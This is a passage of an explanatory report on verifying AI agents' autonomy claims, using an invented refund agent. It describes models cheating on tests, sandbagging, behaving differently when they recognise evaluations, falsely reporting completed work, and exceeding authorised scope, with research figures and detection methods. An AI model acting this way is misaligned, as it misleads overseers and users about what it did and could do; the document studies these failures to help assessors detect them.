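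Attestation doesn't prove that no person was involved, because it covers the program and not the source of its inputs. Presto's original version could have passed, with one attested program turning speech into text and another turning the confirmation into speech, even though a worker entered the order in between. In the refund agent, a tool called "assess photo" could send the picture to a contractor and return the answer as if software had produced it.

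An inspector therefore has to read the attested code and list every outside connection through which a person's decision could enter. If one of them leads to a language model at another company, that company has to attest its software too. The method also relies on trusting the chipmaker and on the sealed area being secure. It cannot detect whether a clerk later reverses a payment.

### Counting every intervention

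People who verify a system's level of autonomy by reading its design would quickly have caught Presto's original version, because the software couldn't work without a person. But they couldn't have found the 70% figure for the later version in its code. Nate had acquired real AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so an inspector might have read working code without learning that contractors were making the purchases.

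Under the design view, a robotaxi that can bring itself to a safe stop without remote staff can remain at Level 4 however often it asks them for advice. This may satisfy few critics. Someone who grades the car by its record of use would care a great deal whether it asks once a month or three times an hour.

Hidden help undermines outside testing the most, because an assisted evaluation begins with a round in which nobody is supposed to help. If the seller secretly supplies help, an agent that can't work alone could earn Level 5. Assessors can avoid much of this problem by running a private copy of the system on their own computers, with no connection to the seller's staff, provided the seller hands over the complete system that customers use.

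Records of use could settle whether hidden people are doing the work, unless the seller withholds them or, like Presto, leaves some of those people out of the count. Critics of autonomy levels would ask who performs each function. Asking who enters the order would have exposed the people missing from Presto's rate, if someone had answered honestly.

Settling a disputed case requires a count of all human interventions, regardless of where the person works or who pays them. For each task the system started, including those it abandoned, the count should record whether anyone advised the system, approved or corrected its work, completed the task or drove, and for how long. An auditor can then compare the total with the hours of labour paid for. If the refund shop paid for 6,400 hours of contract labour and its log shows 20,000 photo decisions of three minutes each, the log accounts for only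 1,000 hours. The contractors may have spent the rest waiting or doing other work, but the shop would have to show that.

A count of human interventions should also include how many people were on duty. A worker who watches the agent all day and never steps in leaves no intervention in the log, yet the shop may depend on that worker to prevent mistakes.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he was preparing legislation on remote assistance that would include reporting requirements. Waymo already publishes the distance its cars cover, which Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* puts at more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026. If Waymo also published the number of requests for advice and the number of times a person moved a car remotely, anyone could calculate the average distance between interventions.

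## Whether systems act the same when tested and report themselves truly

Even a complete count of human interventions covers only the runs that were counted. If the refund agent passes 5 requests in 100 to clerks during an assessment but 15 in 100 once it works in the shop, the certificate is wrong even though nobody hid any workers. This could happen if the agent recognises that it is being assessed and acts differently. An assessor can also reach a wrong result by trusting the agent's own account of what it can do or has done.

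### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell a test from real use. A refund agent might notice that all its customers live at invented addresses, or that every message contains a trap. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can notice a test and carry on as usual.

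If a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test, the measured level can be too high or too low. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also underperform on purpose, or cheat by using its knowledge that the task is a test. The table applies these possibilities to the refund agent.

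| In the test, the agent | In the shop, the agent | Measured level |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a clerk about every doubtful case | Decides those cases alone | Too low |
| Gets hard cases wrong on purpose | Decides them correctly | Too low |
| Finds the expected answers and copies them | Has nothing to copy and needs clerks | Too high |
| Checks every order twice | Skips the checks, so clerks correct its mistakes | Too high |

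An autonomy rating that is too high disappoints the buyer, but one that is too low is a bigger problem for a regulator, because an agent certified at Level 4 could operate at Level 5 as soon as the assessment ends.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examines a check for it that psychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. Suppose an assessor sends 100 refund requests, half of which deserve payment. An agent that only guesses gets about 50 right, and has about 1 chance in 25,000 of getting 30 or fewer. A score of 30 therefore suggests that the agent can identify the right decisions and is avoiding them, unless it has read the policy backwards. But when the researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured answers in certain positions rather than avoiding the right ones, and this check can easily miss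 that.

### How often models notice, and whether it matters

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which an experimental OpenAI model remarked that it was in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during its training. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic later reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two companies used different models and tests, so the figures don't show how much more aware one model is than the other.

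Such remarks give only a lower limit on how often models notice tests, since a model can notice one without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal workings are public. In each, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test questions from real conversations better than chance. Yet a second AI model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the 3,000 answers collected from each model, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The test questions also differed from the real conversations in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

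Asking the model directly gives something closer to an upper limit on its ability to recognize tests. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Changing the wording of the question moved some scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that the models did better than guessing.

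A model that scores well at recognizing tests would still make many mistakes in real use, because tests are rare there. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 conversations are tests, and the model labels 85% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests. It would flag 85 tests and 1,980 real conversations. If the refund agent became more cautious whenever it suspected a test, it would be more cautious with one in five real customers, and the shop's records would show some of the caution seen in the test.

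The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to voice suspicion of a test, the model behaved worse in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other experiments, in which the effect varied in size and direction from model to model. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. These experiments mostly concern harmful or dishonest acts, and an agent might respond differently when it is only deciding whether to ask a clerk.

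Doubt about the results can be enough to stop an assessment. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether an advanced model was aligned (whether it acts as people intend) because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating has made one prominent measurement of a model unusable. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

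| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

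An invented example shows how one set of runs can produce all three. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the assessor drops the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon is therefore shorter than 16 hours, exactly 16 hours or longer, depending on the rule. Dropping runs also leaves less data, and METR had none left for Sol on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

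Suppose a regulator based levels on the time horizon, with thresholds at 8 hours (a working day), 40 hours (a week) and 160 hours (a month). Sol would qualify for any of the three levels on the same runs, depending on the scoring rule. A seller could choose the rule after seeing the results and still report the figure accurately.

For an autonomy claim, an assessor should normally count cheating as failure, because a buyer wants to know what the agent can do within the rules. A refund agent that merely marks cases "resolved" hasn't handled them. The true figure could be lower than 11.3 hours, because METR can only mark down the cheating it detects. It could also be higher, because Sol might have honestly completed some of the tasks it cheated on if it had found no shortcut. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the result partly depends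 on how the testers wrote the task.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged that Sol wasn't significantly more capable than other leading models, but it based that judgment on the long-term trend and on test scores that OpenAI supplied. Anyone who bases an autonomy level on the time horizon should publish the scoring rule, the cheating rate and the horizon under each of the other scoring rules. If those horizons fall into different levels, the test hasn't established the system's level.

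### Predictions of success

The easiest way to learn how far an agent can work alone is to ask it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how reliable the answer is. They had agents built on three models attempt 100 programming tasks. Another agent built on the same model then read the code of each finished solution, without seeing the test results, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

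| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across all models and methods of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed work put the chance of success at 70% or more. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of judging whether the work was correct reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, but most of it remained. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found every tested model overconfident, and several leading models became more so as they worked through tasks with many steps. Most of the models Barkan tested did predict better than chance which tasks they would complete.

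This overconfidence can inflate an agent's autonomy level. Suppose the refund agent sends a case to a clerk only when it estimates its chance of being right at below 70%. If its estimates were as poor as those of the programming agents, it would keep 62% of the cases it was about to get wrong. It would also hand over fewer cases than a better-calibrated agent, so anyone who counted only handovers would grade it as more autonomous.

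### Reports of finished work

Agents also misreport what they have done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses simulated customer-service conversations in which software checks whether the company's records end up correct. In one type of failure, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no such refund.

Advani collected 9,876 runs by models from eight families, of which 1,730 failed. The agent claimed to have done the job in 47% of the failed retail runs and 45% of the failed airline runs. Since 895 of the 4,029 retail runs failed, about one in ten retail runs ended with a false claim of success. Advani labeled the closing messages by their wording, and a manual check of 200 messages agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

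False assurances made up only 3% of failures in telephone and internet support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, although the support tasks also differed from the others in other ways. Advani thinks more such settings need to be studied before anyone can be sure of the cause.

Agents have more to misreport on longer tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and checked which files each agent opened. They counted a file as opened even if the agent saw only one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered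 everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In total, 622 runs, more than half, ended in a misleading report.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers deliberately made the reviews demanding and used only five scenarios, so the rates don't apply to agent work in general. They tried to make the tasks look natural, and argue that the true rates are higher if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching.

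Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found the same problem in ordinary use. They compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work, and 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded. Overstated success was by far the most common problem in these cases, and resolving each one took the user an average of 4.3 more messages.

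Those messages are human interventions, but they happen only if the user notices. If the refund agent reports a payment it never made, no clerk steps in, and the log records the request as completed by the agent alone. The agent will look more autonomous than it is until the customer complains. An assessor should therefore take completed refunds from the payment company's list, not from the agent's messages.

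Assessors who use a language model to read transcripts face the same difficulty. Advani asked five models to pick out the false claims, and none had an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task description, because they took confident closing words as proof of success. Yang and colleagues had more success with a tool that breaks a report into separate claims and checks each against the records. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed claims and false alarms, was 93%, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The studies covered different tasks, but together they suggest that an automated judge should look for evidence of each action instead of forming an overall impression.

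### Descriptions that agents publish

Agents increasingly choose other agents to work with based on descriptions that those agents' developers supply. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard, a developer publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what the agent can do and where to reach it. Another agent reads the card, checks whether the listed abilities fit the job and, if they do, sends the work.

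The protocol lets the provider sign the card but doesn't require it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) explains that a signature helps a reader verify who issued the card and that nobody has altered it. It can't show that the contents are true. If the refund shop signs a card that describes its agent as "fully autonomous", the signature shows other agents only that the shop made the claim.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes two ways a skill's description can be wrong. A skill is a package of instructions and code that extends an agent. Its developer may declare an ability that the code lacks or leave out one that it has. For example, the description of a refund skill might list a fraud check that nobody wrote and omit the skill's ability to change a customer's address. The first mistake overstates what the system can do, while the second hides what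 it could do without asking.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) proposes that an independent assessor inspect each skill, write its description, and sign that description for the exact version inspected. The paper doesn't build such a system and acknowledges that an inspector can miss behaviour. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would work similarly.

### Acting beyond granted authority

An agent can also appear more autonomous by ignoring the limits on its authority. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised without checking back. It also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1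 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it tried to use outside tools even when that could create safety risks.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect. It was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. These accounts give no rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the model overstepped or how much worse it was than its predecessor. But OpenAI gave up a product launch over the results, so it probably didn't exaggerate them.

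This behaviour would raise a system's score on most measures of autonomy. Suppose two refund agents each receive 1,000 requests, and the shop requires a clerk's approval for any refund above $100. The first agent passes 50 such requests to clerks. The second passes on ten and pays the other 40 through an unrestricted payment tool. A count of handovers would suggest that the first agent needs human help in 5% of cases and the second in 1%. Checking the payments against the shop's approval rule would also show 40 breaches by the second agent and none by the first.

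The assessor should therefore count any action outside the agent's authority as a failure, even if the customer deserved the money. If the shop thinks the agent can handle larger refunds, it can raise the limit and have the agent assessed again.

### The case for testing, and what would settle the matter

People who evaluate models share many of these worries. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they think nobody is watching. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI models, still considers test results among the best evidence available on safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another non-profit, sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

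If Mallen is right, a model has little reason to hide its abilities consistently across tests. Deliberate underperformance would then be a smaller worry than overclaiming or cheating, which need no plan beyond the current task. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also supports the defenders of testing, since tests found the problem before any customer had the model.

A test that finds little misbehaviour is harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR warned that future models that misbehaved much less visibly might have learned to evade detection, and that tests before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Its October 2026 call for companies to protect their logs addresses part of this problem.

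Testing under several conditions can reduce the uncertainty. An assessor could send the refund agent the same requests three times, once with a notice that this is a test, once without the notice, and once mixed in with the shop's ordinary traffic. If the agent passes about 5% of the requests to clerks each time, recognising a test makes little difference to how it works. If the rate goes from 5% to 9% to 14%, the announced test has made the agent look more independent than it is.

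A comparison with records of use would be more convincing, but the test requests have to match the real ones. A shop's customers may bring harder cases than the assessor invented. To rule this out, the assessor could take 1,000 requests from the shop's log and send them to a private copy of the same version. Suppose the agent originally passed 90 of them to clerks, but the copy passes on only 50. The assessor should then repeat the run, because an agent can decide the same case differently a second time. If the second run gives 53, chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The remaining explanations are that the copy differs from the product or that the agent treats the replay as a test.

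Using the shop's own log of the refund agent's past conversations also avoids a problem that Li and colleagues found with tests made from real conversations. A common technique is to remove the last reply and have another model write a new one. They found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages, and that these traces changed how much the conversation looked like a test.

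If the replay matched the log, that would settle the question for one version of one agent in one shop, and only for behaviour common enough to appear in 1,000 requests. The shop would have to remove customers' names and card details before handing over the log, and the agent could infer from the gaps that it is being tested.

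## Whether success in new situations shows autonomy

Testing a refund agent on a shop's past requests shows only how it handles similar ones. Someone buying the agent also wants to know what it will do when something changes, such as when a supplier recalls a product. Some researchers think an agent that handles such a change alone is more autonomous than one that needs help. Others would call this capability rather than autonomy, and a cautious designer might prefer an agent that stops and asks a clerk for help.

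### What counts as new

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, noted that no formal definition of novelty worked in more than one field. Definitions differ mainly in whether novelty depends on the world or on the agent. *NovPhy* (2023), which presents a test of physical reasoning, compares several. Pat Langley, a computer scientist, treats novelty as a transformation of elements in the environment. Boult and colleagues consider the world, what the agent observes of it and the agent's own state. Under the stricter definition in *RAPid-Learn* (2022), something is new only if the agent can't work out how it behaves, by reasoning or from experience, and the agent's plan fails as a result.

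Under the strict definition, a change that an agent handles at the first attempt wasn't new to it, so an assessor could measure only how well agents recover from failure. Langley's definition is easier to use because an assessor knows what she changed in the shop but can't know everything a language model has learned.

She still has to ask how far the change is from the system's training and, separately, how far it is from the system's design. If the shop claims a level only for messages in English, a request in Spanish is outside the operating domain, although the model has probably read a great deal of Spanish. A request about a kind of order that the shop introduced last week may be inside the domain but unlike anything in the training data. The new kind of order is the better test of the claim, because the shop has promised that the agent will handle it. The agent can pass the customer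 who writes in Spanish to a clerk without breaching the claim.

### Detecting, characterising and adapting

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a programme on this problem called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, AI systems had mastered chess and Go, which have rigid rules, but adapted poorly to an adversary's surprise actions or unfamiliar terrain. The programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023. In one project, researchers at the University of Southern California and Purdue University planned to teach an AI system Monopoly and then change the rules (USC Viterbi, *Want to Teach an AI Novelty*, 2020).

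SAIL-ON defines novelty as a situation that violates an assumption, stated or unstated, in the agent's model of its environment. A system has to detect the change, characterise it and adapt. Suppose the refund shop starts selling bundles of three items for one price. The agent detects the change if it notices that some orders look different, characterises it if it works out that one price now covers several items, and adapts if it calculates refunds accordingly. An agent that detects the change but can't characterise it can still ask a clerk, whereas one that never detects it will keep paying the wrong sums.

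*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) argues that a domain's complexity affects the difficulty of all three steps. For example, a new fee is easy to notice in Monopoly, where the board shows every price, but easy to miss in a shop with 40,000 products.

A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight kinds. The table adds an invented example of each from the refund shop.

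| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The shop starts selling gift cards |
| Agents | Customers' own AI agents begin to send requests |
| Actions | The payment service can now split a refund between two cards |
| Relations | Two customers can now share one order |
| Interactions | A refund now cancels the loyalty points the customer earned |
| Environments | The shop opens in a country with different consumer law |
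| Goals | The owner now cares more about keeping customers than about saving money |
| Events | A supplier recalls a product |

An agent might handle gift cards but never notice that the owner's priorities have changed, so an assessor should test several kinds of change.

### A protocol, worked through

An assessor could run a novelty probe on a private copy of the refund agent, with simulated customers.

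1. Baseline: she sends ordinary requests until the success rate is steady, and counts how often the agent reports a change when there hasn't been one.
2. Undisclosed change: she changes one thing without telling the agent or its seller. The shop's written policy must cover the new cases, or there will be no right answer to score.
3. Detection: she counts the requests between the change and the first logged action that treats the new cases differently. The agent's own statement that it noticed isn't enough.
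4. Fall: she compares the lowest success rate after the change with the baseline.
5. Recovery: she counts the requests until the success rate returns to the baseline, and records any human help, including an engineer's edits to the agent's instructions.

In this invented example, the assessor introduces bundles after 400 requests, and every later request concerns a bundle. The policy entitles a customer who returns one item to that item's share of the bundle's price.

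| Requests | Agent A, correct per 100 | Agent B, correct per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–400, before the change | 95 | 95 |
| 401–500 | 40 | 75 |
| 501–600 | 55 | 75 |
| 601–700 | 75 | 75 |
| 701–800 | 90 | 75 |
| 801–900 | 95 | 75 |
| 901–1,000 | 95 | 75 |
| Average | 83 | 83 |

Agent A changes its procedure after 20 bundle requests. It tries several ways of splitting the price, and simulated customers object until it finds the right one. Its success rate falls by 55 points and takes 400 requests to recover. Agent B never notices the change. It keeps refunding the full price, which is right for the three-quarters of customers who return the whole bundle, so its success rate falls by only 20 points but doesn't recover.

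A buyer who saw only the averages would think the agents equally good. If the shop keeps selling bundles over 6,000 requests, Agent A will get 93% right and Agent B 75%. But if a change like this happens every 200 requests and Agent A makes as many mistakes each time, it will get fewer than half right, and Agent B will be the better choice. In this example, the two agents would do equally well with one change every 600 requests.

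The assessor needs the number of false reports from the baseline to interpret the detection delay. An agent that wrongly suspects a change in 5% of ordinary requests has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in any 20, so it could seem to detect bundles quickly by luck. She also needs to test more than one kind of change, because she can learn a lot about how the agent handles bundles from the 600 bundle requests but very little about how it would handle recalls.

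### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, has built a much larger test of how systems handle new situations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 turn-based games played on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of the world would help as little as possible.

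They also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, two games with 200-line solutions would fail this check if a single 200-line program solved both.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level at first sight. For each level, it ranked the people who finished by how many actions they took and used the upper-median player as the human baseline, h. A model that takes a actions scores

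level score = (h/a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a model takes 10, 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first four and fails the last. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0. Its game score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.25)/15, or about 27%, although it finished four levels out of five. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished 62.7% of the games.

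The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

When the Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives newer figures from results the Foundation published on 4 December.

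| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The rise in the Standard column is the fairer measure of how much models have improved, because the top scores in the Provider Adapter column leave little room for improvement. With the Provider Adapter, Astra finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the human baseline.

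### The same model, 37 points apart

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them.

OpenAI had already found how much the harness matters with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the history grew. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. For Astra, the harness mattered more than how hard the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard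 score. TNW also criticises the press, itself included, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should succeed without special memory features. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that real products use. ARC Prize now reports both results side by side.

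OpenAI's position suits autonomy claims better. A shop buys an agent with its harness, and an agent that forgets its reasoning between steps will need more help from clerks, whatever its model could do with a better memory. If a standard required 90% on this test, GPT-6 Astra would pass with one setup and fail with another. A certificate should therefore name the harness and its settings as well as the model.

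A harness can also contain the answers. To make this point, the Foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying what people did. In a less extreme case, researchers at Duke University wrote a harness while working with a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. An assessor has to read the harness to know whether it supplies memory, which helps with any long task, or strategies, which help only where they fit.

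Vendors' own figures are hard to use. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 in the vendor's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Without an outside check on private games, a buyer can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to other work.

### Leaked and guessable tests

A test of how a system handles new problems stops working once developers have trained on similar ones. The Foundation suspects this happened to its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention the test or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to the colour the test uses for each number. Developers could have prepared for the private puzzles without seeing them, by having a model generate and solve millions of similar ones.

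For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation published only 25 games and deliberately made the other 110 different from them. It uses 55 of those 110 for its competition and shares them with a very small number of partners. It tests commercial models on the other 55. Those models run on their developers' computers, so the Foundation accepts a small risk that these games will leak.

Keeping the test games secret doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. Teams that build systems specifically for the competition show how well a prepared system can score. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the private games. A press release about the runner-up, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, reports that it finished only 1.40 points behind. These systems adapted to games they hadn't seen, but their makers knew what sort of game to expect.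 A commercial model's score doesn't show whether its developer prepared it in the same way, so an assessor would have to look for similar games in the training records.

Guessing is easier to rule out. The Foundation rejected levels that a player making random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from some opening levels that teach the controls. It also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, so it can't win by trying everything.

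Low scores need as much care to interpret as high ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) states in its full title that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. If so, a model could fail because it misreads the grid rather than because it can't adapt. The Foundation disagrees and cites the Duke result, in which a model that had scored 0% solved a game through the same interface once it had a suitable strategy. A result from one game can't settle the question for the other 134. If the refund agent succeeds less often after the shop changes its order form, an assessor faces the same ambiguity, because the agent may have failed to read the form or to understand the change.

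### Adapting for an hour or for good

In the Standard harness, a model's notes last for one game and the model itself doesn't change, so it would have to work out the rules again if it played the next day. Langley's *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2020) goes further and asks for agents that respond to sudden, long-lasting changes, a property he calls "radical autonomy".

An assessor can test whether adaptation lasts by removing a change and later reintroducing it. Suppose she removes bundles from the refund test for a week and then reintroduces them. If Agent A falls from 95% to 40% again, it had adapted only for as long as its notes lasted. If it falls to 90%, it kept most of what it learned. The learning needn't be stored in the model, since a harness can save notes to a file and load them later. According to Faisal, Fox and colleagues won the Foundation's 2026 paper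 prize with a method that gives a model the full record of what it saw and did, and lets it search that record with code.

A certificate is harder to maintain for an agent that keeps learning, because the agent becomes less like the version the assessor tested and can learn the wrong thing. Agent A learned from customers' objections how to split bundle prices, so dishonest customers who objected often enough might teach it to overpay. A certifier could limit in advance what the agent may change about its own work, as the FDA does for planned updates to medical software.

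### Stopping to ask

A designer could object that the test rewards the wrong behaviour, because a good agent in an unfamiliar situation should stop and ask. *AI Autonomy* (2023), an article on agents that learn while in use, accepts that doing nothing may be the right response to something new, and that a wrong decision carries risk.

An agent should ask for help when the expected loss from acting alone is greater than the cost of the help. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $40 on average and a clerk's help costs $2. Asking is then cheaper whenever the agent has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Agent A made 60 mistakes in its first 100 bundle requests. Those mistakes would have cost a real shop $2,400, while a clerk could have handled all 100 requests for $200.

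ARC-AGI-3 can't measure whether an agent asks for help when it should, because the player has nobody to ask. A wrong move also only lowers the score. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed mechanics and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A high score shows that a model can work out how to act in an unfamiliar environment, but not that it can recognize when it shouldn't attempt a task.

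A separate test can check whether a model stays within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes giving models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they go beyond that scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures. A good result also doesn't guarantee that the next version will stay in scope, since GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, overstepped in internal tests.

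The novelty protocol can accommodate an agent that asks for help if the assessor separately records the requests it got right alone, got wrong alone and passed on. Suppose Agent C sends its first 30 bundle requests to a clerk, learns the rule from the answers and handles the other 570 alone at its usual 95% success rate. It passed on 5% of the bundle requests, as the shop's original claim allows. Most shops would prefer Agent C to Agent A, even though Agent C needed people and Agent A didn't.

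### Adaptation as autonomy or as capability

Langley defines autonomy to include adaptation. *AI Autonomy* similarly says that autonomous agents should learn from their own interactions with people and their environment, without engineers. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 call the ability to set goals without instructions "a cornerstone of autonomy", although they present the benchmark as a measure of intelligence.

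Feng and colleagues, who treat autonomy as a design choice, would count a model's mastery of an unfamiliar game as capability, not autonomy. Under SAE International's scale, a Level 4 car that encounters conditions outside its operating domain only has to stop safely. On this view, autonomy doesn't require adaptation. A driverless shuttle on a closed track, for example, can run for years without human help because nothing new happens there.

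Whether success in new situations shows autonomy depends on the operating domain that the autonomy claim covers. If that domain includes change, people have to deal with any changes the agent can't handle. If the domain is stable, or the change falls outside it, adaptability is a capability that the claim doesn't require.

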